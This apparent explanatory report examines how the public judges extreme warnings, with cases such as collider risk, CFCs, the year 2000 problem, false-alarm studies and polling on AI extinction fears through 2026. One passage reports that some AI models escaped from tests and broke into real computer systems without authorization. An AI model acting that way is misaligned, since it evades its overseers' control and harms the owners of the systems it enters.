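| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

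The first answer fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000, which is more than any plausible change of mind about the future could explain.

The format and the examples had both changed at once. Percentages bring to mind whole numbers from 1 to 99, so a person who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write 1%, and few would think of writing 0.00001%. The examples included a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes a US president. These may have pulled the answers down. One reader of the announcement proposed giving the same examples as percentages, which would separate the two explanations.

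Kunreuther and colleagues recommended comparisons much like these, but their participants were judging a probability they were given, while the graduates had to estimate one themselves. Comparisons that help people understand a probability can also influence their estimates.

Neither answer deserves much trust. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, or about 1 in 13 million by 2100. The graduates' lower answer therefore makes extinction from all causes about as unlikely as a large asteroid impact. Their other answers, however, were strangely gloomy. Bridget Williams, in a summary written with the institute, reports that their median forecast was for extinction in 2500, with only 9 billion more people born before then. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take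 about 70 years. Most of the graduates had probably never thought about these questions and were making up numbers on the spot.

A poll that asks for a percentage can't show how likely the public thinks extinction is. It is more useful for comparing groups or years, provided the question stays exactly the same. Even then, it will barely distinguish people who mean one in a thousand from people who mean one in ten million, because both are likely to answer 0% or 1%. Pollsters could ask separate random groups for percentages and for odds, and publish both results.

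Experts may have the same problem to a lesser degree. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it probably mattered less for the experts, most of whom already had views on the subject. Nobody had tested this on experts at the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked about extinction in three wordings. These varied the cause and the time limit, but all used the phrase "What probability do you put on".

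### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In 2008 physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, were preparing to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An older fear about colliders was that a collision might create a speck of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Another was that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state and destroy the universe from that point outward.

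Physicists replied that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can produce. The Moon has survived these collisions, so they must be extremely unlikely to destroy anything.

A layperson can follow this reply, and it depends more on observation than on untested theory, but it had gaps. A cosmic ray usually hits something nearly at rest, so whatever it creates moves off fast and has little chance to react. Two beams colliding head-on could create something slow enough to stay and grow. Physicists had allowed for this when they assessed an earlier American collider, the RHIC, and put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

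In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the argument. If planets did sometimes blow up this way, observers would exist only on the planets that had survived, so the Earth's survival alone could not prove that the collisions were safe. Tegmark and Bostrom used evidence on when planets formed to correct for this, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. By then the RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the incomplete argument.

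For black holes, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments in 2008, each of which would still work if the previous one failed:

- Several theories imply that such small black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived.
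- If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but did not publish a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by at least 40 zeros) in a talk at Oxford.

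### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues objected to taking any such figure at face value. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound, but the argument might contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000:

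P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had said 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the total would still be about one in a million, so a listener would learn almost nothing from the smaller number.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that the leading journals get. Errors can be in the arithmetic, the model, or the theory behind it. Highly competent scientists can make such errors even when they know that lives depend on the answer. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because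 their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

When an estimated probability is already close to zero, allowing for unknown errors in the argument behind it nearly always raises the estimate, because it can hardly go any lower.

The method's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Something can still be safe even if the proof of its safety contains a mistake. The total risk depends heavily on this number, as the table shows for a report with a risk estimate of one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

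| Risk if the report is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows how likely the collider would be to cause a disaster if the argument for its safety were flawed, so they worked out how low that probability would have to be. If society would accept an average of up to 1,000 deaths for the experiment, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the risk was that low without a substantial argument, and wanted people from several fields to study the question further.

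That is a fair demand when the possible loss is the whole Earth. But 0.15% is a high probability for an event that no accepted theory predicts, and a critic who thinks the true figure is higher also needs an argument. Giddings and Mangano took the right kind of approach, because independent arguments are unlikely to all be wrong. For a layperson, learning that there were three such arguments was more informative than hearing the figure 10⁻⁴⁰.

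The collider has since run for years without harm. This hardly helps to show whose estimate of the risk was right, because a decade without harm is almost equally likely whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

### Pascal's mugging

A listener who takes tiny probabilities seriously can end up making ridiculous choices. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines that Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, meets a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to repay Pascal for his wallet with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man will deliver, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the offer is worth 100 on average, so he hands it over.

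Yudkowsky, who gave the problem its name, discussed a similar case in 2007. It shows the trouble with lowering the threshold for action as the stakes grow, since anyone can easily invent a larger number.

The simplest defence is to ignore every probability below some cutoff, such as one in a billion, and many people seem to do something like this. A cutoff protects them from "Pascal's mugging", in which someone makes a demand by threatening enormous but very improbable harm. It also saves the time they would otherwise spend on an endless supply of remote dangers, and they don't have to distinguish a chance of one in a quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller, which nobody can do reliably.

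Ignoring every probability below a cutoff is a problem because the size of a probability depends on how one divides up the danger. Suppose a factory has a one in a million chance of exploding on any given day, and its owner ignores all chances that small. The owner will never take precautions, even though the chance of an explosion over 30 years is about 1 in 90. A cutoff also treats a small chance of one death the same way as an equally small chance of eight billion deaths.

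Pascal hints at a better defence early in the dialogue, when he says he would find a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than a promise of 100. If a promise becomes less believable at least as fast as it grows, the mugger gains nothing by making it bigger. Ord and colleagues offer another defence when they discuss whether their method would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two imaginary risks cancel out. Similarly, a magical stranger might as easily reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. A warning deserves more attention when a plausible mechanism makes one choice more dangerous than the other, as with CFCs.

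These defences do not work in every case. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who appeals to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential instead of magic. If the future could contain an enormous number of people, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction might seem to outweigh almost anything one could do for people alive today. A listener can't reject that argument for lack of a mechanism, so they have to question either the probabilities or the rule of multiplying them by the stakes.

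Critics sometimes compare warnings about AI to Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the comparison does not fit, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A sceptic may reject those claims, but even the graduates' lower answer, 1 in 30 million, is more than 300 million times the probability Pascal gave the mugger. Multiplied by a population of eight billion, that answer gives an average of about 270 deaths, roughly as many as in the crash of a large airliner.

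## How often warnings prove false, and which shortcuts would have worked

A shortcut should be judged by what a layperson using it would have concluded before anyone knew how the warning would turn out. The table compares the four historical cases, with two rows for the year 2000 problem because the engineers' warning and the popular one were so different. Nobody surveyed how absurd the warnings sounded, so the second column is a rough judgment based on what people said at the time.

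| Warning | How it sounded | Who warned, and their interest | Evidence at the time | Cost of the precaution | Verdict now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing could spread cancer | Like *Frankenstein*, to some | Biologists who delayed their own work | A possible chain of events that nobody had tested | Low: a pause, then containment | False alarm, as far as anyone can tell |
| CFCs would thin the ozone layer | Like science fiction, to the industry | Chemists with nothing to sell | Known chemistry and calculations, but no observed loss | Very low for spray cans, higher for refrigerators | True, and too mild about Antarctica |
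| Smoke from a nuclear war would ruin harvests | Apocalyptic | Scientists, some of whom wanted disarmament | A crude climate model | High: deep cuts in arsenals | Unsettled |
| Unrepaired computers would fail in 2000 | Ordinary | Engineers, and consultants who sold repairs | Faults found in tests | High: hundreds of billions of dollars | True |
| Society would collapse in 2000 | Extreme | No particular group of experts | Guesses about how failures would spread | Low for a household that bought tinned food | Almost certainly false |

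### The shortcuts applied to the cases

Nuclear winter can't count as evidence for or against any shortcut while the science is unsettled. Of the other four warnings, two were true and two were false.

| Shortcut | Gene-splicing epidemic (false) | Ozone loss (true) | Year 2000 faults (true) | Year 2000 collapse (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt whatever sounds absurd | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
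| Believe recognized experts | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Believe people with nothing to gain | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Unclear |
| Doubt, because earlier alarms failed | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Some of these entries are debatable. Many people in Cambridge took the gene-splicing warning seriously, so a listener there might not have found it absurd.

Judging warnings by their absurdity or by the warner's expertise works best, with three right answers each. But someone who tossed a coin for each warning would get at least three right almost a third of the time. The two shortcuts' errors also had different consequences. Trusting the biologists' expertise delayed some research by months, whereas dismissing the chemists' warning as absurd meant ignoring a danger that grew with every year of CFC production.

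Judging a warning by the motives of the people who gave it was the least successful shortcut. The biologists gave up some of their own work and were still wrong about the epidemic, and the computer consultants profited from a fault that was real.

People who dismiss every warning because earlier ones failed will miss every true one, so how often they are right depends entirely on what share of warnings are true.

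The shortcut based on probability is missing from the table because none of the warnings came with a usable number.

Trusting experts would have worked better if people had looked for specialists in the weakest step of each scenario. In the gene-splicing scenario, that step was the spread of laboratory bacteria among people, and the specialists in gut infections at Asilomar doubted it could happen. Someone who followed this rule would have been right about all four settled warnings. That is limited evidence for the rule, because it is easy to design one that fits cases whose outcomes are already known.

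Weighing the burden of a precaution against the possible loss would have worked well for easy precautions, such as using roll-on deodorant or weakened bacteria. It would have helped much less with nuclear disarmament or the largest repair programmes, which were burdensome and whose value depended on how likely the danger was.

### Counting more warnings

Four famous cases cannot show how often extreme warnings are true. Two of three were true if we leave out nuclear winter and, for the year 2000, count only the engineers' warning. Even if those three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of warnings that are true would run from about 9% to 99%. They are not a random sample, because people remember them for the great arguments they caused.

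Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, used a longer list, compiled by another researcher, of 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. He waited a generation for the science to settle before judging them, and found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources' review of his book.

Mazur also looked for early signs that separated true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more likely to be true if they came from normal research at a recognized scientific institution rather than from a government agency or a campaign group, and if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. Hyped warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others. This suggests that the publicity campaign for nuclear winter, which annoyed many scientists, is little evidence for or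 against the theory.

These signs can mislead in particular cases. Both counted against Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, whose warning about the pesticide DDT was one of the most important in the history of the environmental movement. Carson wrote as a journalist and citizen rather than as a research scientist, and her book appeared soon after two other scares. The letter from Berg's committee, by contrast, came from leading research scientists.

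Hansen and Tickner's 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, seems to imply a much lower rate of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks, and concluded that only four were.

They used a strict definition. Regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose it. Their list of cases gives these totals:

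| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| The science was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk might increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The figure of four in 88 is the share of alleged false alarms that met this definition, not the share of all warnings that prove false. The definition leaves out some warnings that most people would call false alarms, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, but the scare does not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Among the 28 real risks and four genuine false alarms, one in eight warnings was false. If all 11 unregulated alarms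 were also false, adding them would raise the share to about a third.

Another objection is that Hansen and Tickner were too quick to call a risk real. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that they treated deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical links as proven causes, and that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

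Acid rain shows how hard it can be to sort true warnings from false ones. A US government assessment in 1996 found damage to some sensitive mountain forests but no known harm to most forests. Hansen and Tickner count this as a real risk, but someone who had heard that acid rain was killing the forests might call the warning exaggerated. Averted disasters are also hard to classify. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) notes that the public sometimes mistakes a near miss for a false alarm, or the reverse. Hansen and Tickner's cases also leave out forgotten warnings, because most came from a few books by people who wanted to show that regulators overreact.

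Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but they did not count missed warnings in the same way. The agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, contained only missed warnings, because its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable.

### A reasonable false alarm

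Swine flu was one of the four genuine false alarms. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, in New Jersey, fell ill and one died. The cause was a new strain of flu that resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford consulted leading experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country.

The usual shortcuts supported the warnings. The experts who gave them were eminent and agreed with each other, and every known new strain had caused a major epidemic. But this was another base rate drawn from only a handful of cases.

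The stakes also favoured action. Ford asked Congress for $135 million for the vaccine programme, and the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. The programme was worth its price if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 3.5%, assuming the vaccine would have prevented all of a loss that size.

The epidemic never came. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The syndrome affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

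Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. The process was weaker, because the committee never properly discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Some officials thought that distributing it would then take too long. Two studies, one of volunteers and one of monkeys, had also suggested that the virus was mild. A government that treats a warning as simply true or false can easily miss a cheaper, partial precaution, such as storing the vaccine.

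### Clarke and Eddy's "Cassandras"

A listener cannot tell from averages like Mazur's which warning to believe. Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, two national security experts, tried to answer that question by studying experts whom people had wrongly ignored. They call such an expert a Cassandra, after the princess in Greek myth who foresaw the fall of Troy but could not persuade anyone.

In an interview with Big Think, Clarke explained that their template has four headings, each with several criteria:

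- the person giving the warning;
- the decision maker who has to respond;
- the issue, including anything that makes the warning hard to accept;
- the critics, including what they leave unsaid.

Some of the criteria are about evidence. Clarke told an audience at MIT that genuine Cassandras give their data to other experts and invite them to prove it wrong (MIT News). Other criteria explain why people ignore good warnings. Decision makers ask which other experts agree, though someone who notices a danger early will have few supporters. They also dismiss a disaster because it has never happened before, which Clarke calls "first occurrence syndrome." This fits the experiments in which people judged events possible if they had heard of something similar.

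All seven of Clarke and Eddy's past examples were "accurate visions of looming disasters", according to Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017). This is a weakness because calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often a sign appears in false warnings as well as in true ones. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) also says Clarke and Eddy are better than average at choosing warnings to investigate but do not convincingly explain how they do it.

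The historical cases show the same problem. Molina and Rowland, whose warning proved correct, fit the template very well, but so do the biologists who signed Berg's letter, even though the epidemic they feared never happened.

The template is still useful as a list of bad reasons for rejecting a warning. For example, "It has never happened before" is a poor objection to a warning about a new technology. But a warning that people rejected for bad reasons may still be false. Clarke therefore goes too far in *Cultivating Cassandras* when he describes the experts in the book's studies of possible future disasters as "very likely to be right". Those studies, which include sea-level rise and powerful AI, could provide a fairer test because Clarke and Eddy chose them before knowing the outcomes.

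### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

People who have experienced false alarms may ignore the next warning even if it is true. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this by threatening volunteers with an electric shock, cancelling it and then threatening them again. The false alarm reduced their fear of the second threat. Since people may feel less afraid and still take precautions, he also ran experiments in which they could protect themselves. Three successive warnings gave them three minutes to act before the shock, and most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

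In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties across parts of the United States with different rates of false alarms. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. These effects are large, but places with more false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect casualties.

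*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Its survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern states found that participants did not know how common false alarms were in their own counties, and that the actual rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Surprisingly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they protected themselves. These findings make it less clear how false alarms would cause the extra deaths, but they do not invalidate the casualty figures, because deaths are hard to miscount and people may misreport what they do.

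*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which 354 students each played the manager of a road company and decided on 60 winter nights whether to spread salt. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised most of the students, and the researchers controlled its false alarms by varying how high the chance had to be before it recommended salt. The results below come from LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, the dissertation that first reported the experiment.

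| Chance of freezing at which the computer recommended salt | Nights it recommended salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

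Students who received the most false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less closely and made more expensive decisions than those in the 20% group. The differences were about half a standard deviation for compliance and cost, and about 0.3 standard deviations for trust. Some of the lower compliance may have been sensible, because salting at a 10% chance of freezing was bad advice. LeClerc and Joslyn called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" in why people ignore warnings (InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*).

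The experiment also tested Roulston and Smith's suggestion that forecasters might keep the public's trust by not issuing warnings about less likely events. Raising the probability threshold for a warning from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At 40%, the computer failed to warn of most of the freezing nights, and students followed its advice less.

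Telling people the chance of freezing worked better. Among students whose computer used the 20% threshold, it reduced the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night, or about 0.9 standard deviations, and led them to follow the advice more closely.

### Why technology warnings are different

The students learned within moments whether each warning was right, and they received dozens from the same source. Residents of a tornado-prone county also hear repeated warnings from one weather service about one kind of danger. They can form an opinion of that service, and the service can check and improve its forecasts.

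Extreme warnings about technology come years apart, from different people, about different dangers. The engineers who worried about two-digit dates had nothing to do with the biologists who worried about bacteria, so a mistake by one group is little reason to doubt the other. If listeners judged each group separately, false alarms would do less damage than they do with weather. But listeners may remember only that experts predicted disaster and nothing happened. A false alarm about one technology could then reduce trust in people who had no part in it, and there would be few confirmed warnings to restore that trust. The weather studies can't show which effect is stronger.

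Even for weather, trust can survive a false alarm. LeClerc cites hurricane research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would evacuate again. LeClerc also cites a study of warning systems for drivers, who were more tolerant of false alarms when they could see what had caused them. A scientist whose warning proves wrong might therefore preserve some trust by explaining why it seemed reasonable and what later evidence changed. The biologists could do this after the experiments on mice. It is much harder when people may have averted a disaster, because nobody can point to harm that didn't happen.

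Scientists also can't just attach a probability to their warnings, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can check whether it freezes on about 30% of the nights when they say 30%, but nobody can check a probability of human extinction that way. Probabilities can also make people too relaxed about unlikely dangers. In an earlier version of the road experiment, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 17%. When the chance was between about 17% and 23%, students who were shown the probability salted less often than students who saw only the forecast temperature. LeClerc suggested telling people how much more likely than usual an event was, but noted that in medicine such comparisons can make people too cautious.

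## What the public made of warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and executives had signed it. When the research organization Rethink Priorities showed the statement to a sample of Americans, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

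Many people were worried before they heard from the signatories. In a Monmouth University poll in February 2023, 55% of Americans said they were very or somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in a 2015 survey.

A person can reasonably worry about a disaster they think has a 1% chance of happening, so Rethink Priorities also asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The median answer was 15%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. These numbers are probably no more reliable than the college graduates' estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which depended heavily on the format of the question.

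### Why some Americans disagreed

Rethink Priorities then asked another 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. Its researchers identified the themes in comments from the 342 people who disagreed, and a comment could have more than one theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
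| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable enough to do such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only about ten people, roughly one in a hundred of those surveyed, called the fear science fiction. That is surprisingly few, given how much people who warn about AI worry about sounding like a film. But the table may undercount the people who were influenced by how absurd the idea seemed. Many of those who said AI would not cause extinction gave no reason, and some of them may have rejected the idea because it was so strange. As Rethink Priorities acknowledged, people do not always know why they believe something and may make up a reason when a researcher asks.

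The most common objection was about priorities, probably because of how the statement was worded. Agreeing with it meant ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which someone who thinks AI is dangerous could still refuse to do. Many people named climate change, which was not in the statement, as more urgent. Younger people were especially likely to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% of the younger half, against 27.8% of the older half). The researchers had not set out to test this and recommended checking it in a larger sample.

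About half of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, that AI was not a threat yet, or both. Both reasons are compatible with believing that AI could eventually cause a catastrophe. Many people seemed to think that AI did not need to be a priority in 2023 if it could not cause extinction that year. That follows only if there will still be time to act once the danger is obvious. With CFCs, much of the later damage was already unavoidable by the time the danger was obvious.

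Some of the people who expected humans to stay in control thought that an AI could do nothing without an instruction. That became harder to believe in the summer of 2026, when, according to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that some of their models had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems. The incidents showed that AI could act in ways its developers had not authorized, though not that it could kill everyone.

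The sample came from an online panel and the researchers did not weight it to match the population, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how common each reason was among Americans. They are more useful for showing that people can worry about AI and still rank it below other problems. A poll about AI alone can't detect this, because respondents don't have to choose between AI and other problems.

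### The warnings of September 2026

By 2026 many of the people giving the warnings worked for the companies building the technology. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

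On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" this decade. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two senior colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said more senior employees were generally more concerned.

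Axios wrote that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but that not taking them seriously would be reckless, since the people giving them had seen models the public had not. This is the difficulty Goldman described. The insiders' access made their opinion worth more, but outsiders could not check it without the same access.

Four days later Amodei said that the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). He called the speed of progress a "warning sign" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Other major developers backed an essay in which he made the same appeal (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). President Donald Trump disagreed, and on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity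 a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that others had said much the same before and reached far fewer people. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", had about one million views. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, is a Nobel prizewinner and far more eminent than Coxon.

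Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference. In early 2026 most Americans turned against new AI data centres, partly because they feared higher electricity bills. By September a warning about AI had a large audience that already disliked the industry. This is plausible, although Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got little attention. The summer's break-ins may have mattered more, because they gave people a real event to connect with the warning.

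Luck may have helped too. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence of whether Coxon was right. It also doesn't show how many people believed him, since it includes people who read the post and dismissed it.

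### The polls that followed

The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September, within a week of Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. This total combines 26% who called the risk moderate, 20% who called it significant and 17% who said destruction was "almost certain". The last group seems more pessimistic than Hubinger, who put the risk "above 10%", but Hubinger was talking about one decade and the poll set no time limit.

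Later in the month, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As in Monmouth's poll, the question was about concern, so the result does not show that 73% thought extinction likely.

When asked to choose, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Coxon and his colleagues were mainly warning about AI that nobody could control, so many people who shared their alarm may have been worried about a different danger.

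Most people wanted AI to develop more slowly, but the share who wanted it to stop depended on the choices they were given. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some of the 48% in the Public First poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

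Many Americans still wanted a slower pace in October, when 64% said AI was developing "too fast" in a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)).

### A new political divide

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry that AI would cause the end of humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

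Conservatives could hear the same warnings over those three years, so the warnings alone can't explain why liberals became more worried. Cultural cognition, as described by Kahan and colleagues, is one possible explanation. Trump has made AI development an economic priority, which may have led his supporters to discount the danger and his opponents to take it more seriously. Liberals may also have become more suspicious of technology companies for other reasons. The YouGov figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

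The size of the divide depends on the question. The last row of this table comes from an 18–21 September poll described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Opinion | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 points |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 points |
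| The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 points |

The gap is widest on the last question, which counts only strong answers. On the milder question, most Trump voters saw a real risk within a day or so of the president calling it a hoax, and 44% of them supported a pause. Some had answered before he spoke, so the poll is a poor test of his influence. Still, opinion about AI in September 2026 was much less divided than the two camps' leaders might suggest. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had also called the risk "scary as hell".

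### Did the September warnings change opinion?

Nobody can tell from national polls whether Coxon and his colleagues caused these high figures. The whole country heard the news at once, so there was no comparable group that had missed it. Other events could also have affected the answers. Within about a week of the resignation, Amodei had called for a slowdown and Trump had dismissed the danger, and the break-ins were still recent.

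The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked the same question in March, months before the break-ins and the resignation, and again in September, after them. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the opposite, nearly the same as in March. People may have become more afraid of extinction in the meantime without changing their minds about daily life, but there was no general collapse in opinion of AI.

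A larger change seems to have happened earlier. Around the time of the 2023 statement, Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans leaned towards thinking AI would do more good than harm, and 31% towards more harm. The two surveys used different samples and wording, so the exact size of the reversal is uncertain. But if Americans had already turned against AI by March 2026, they were ready to believe the September warnings.

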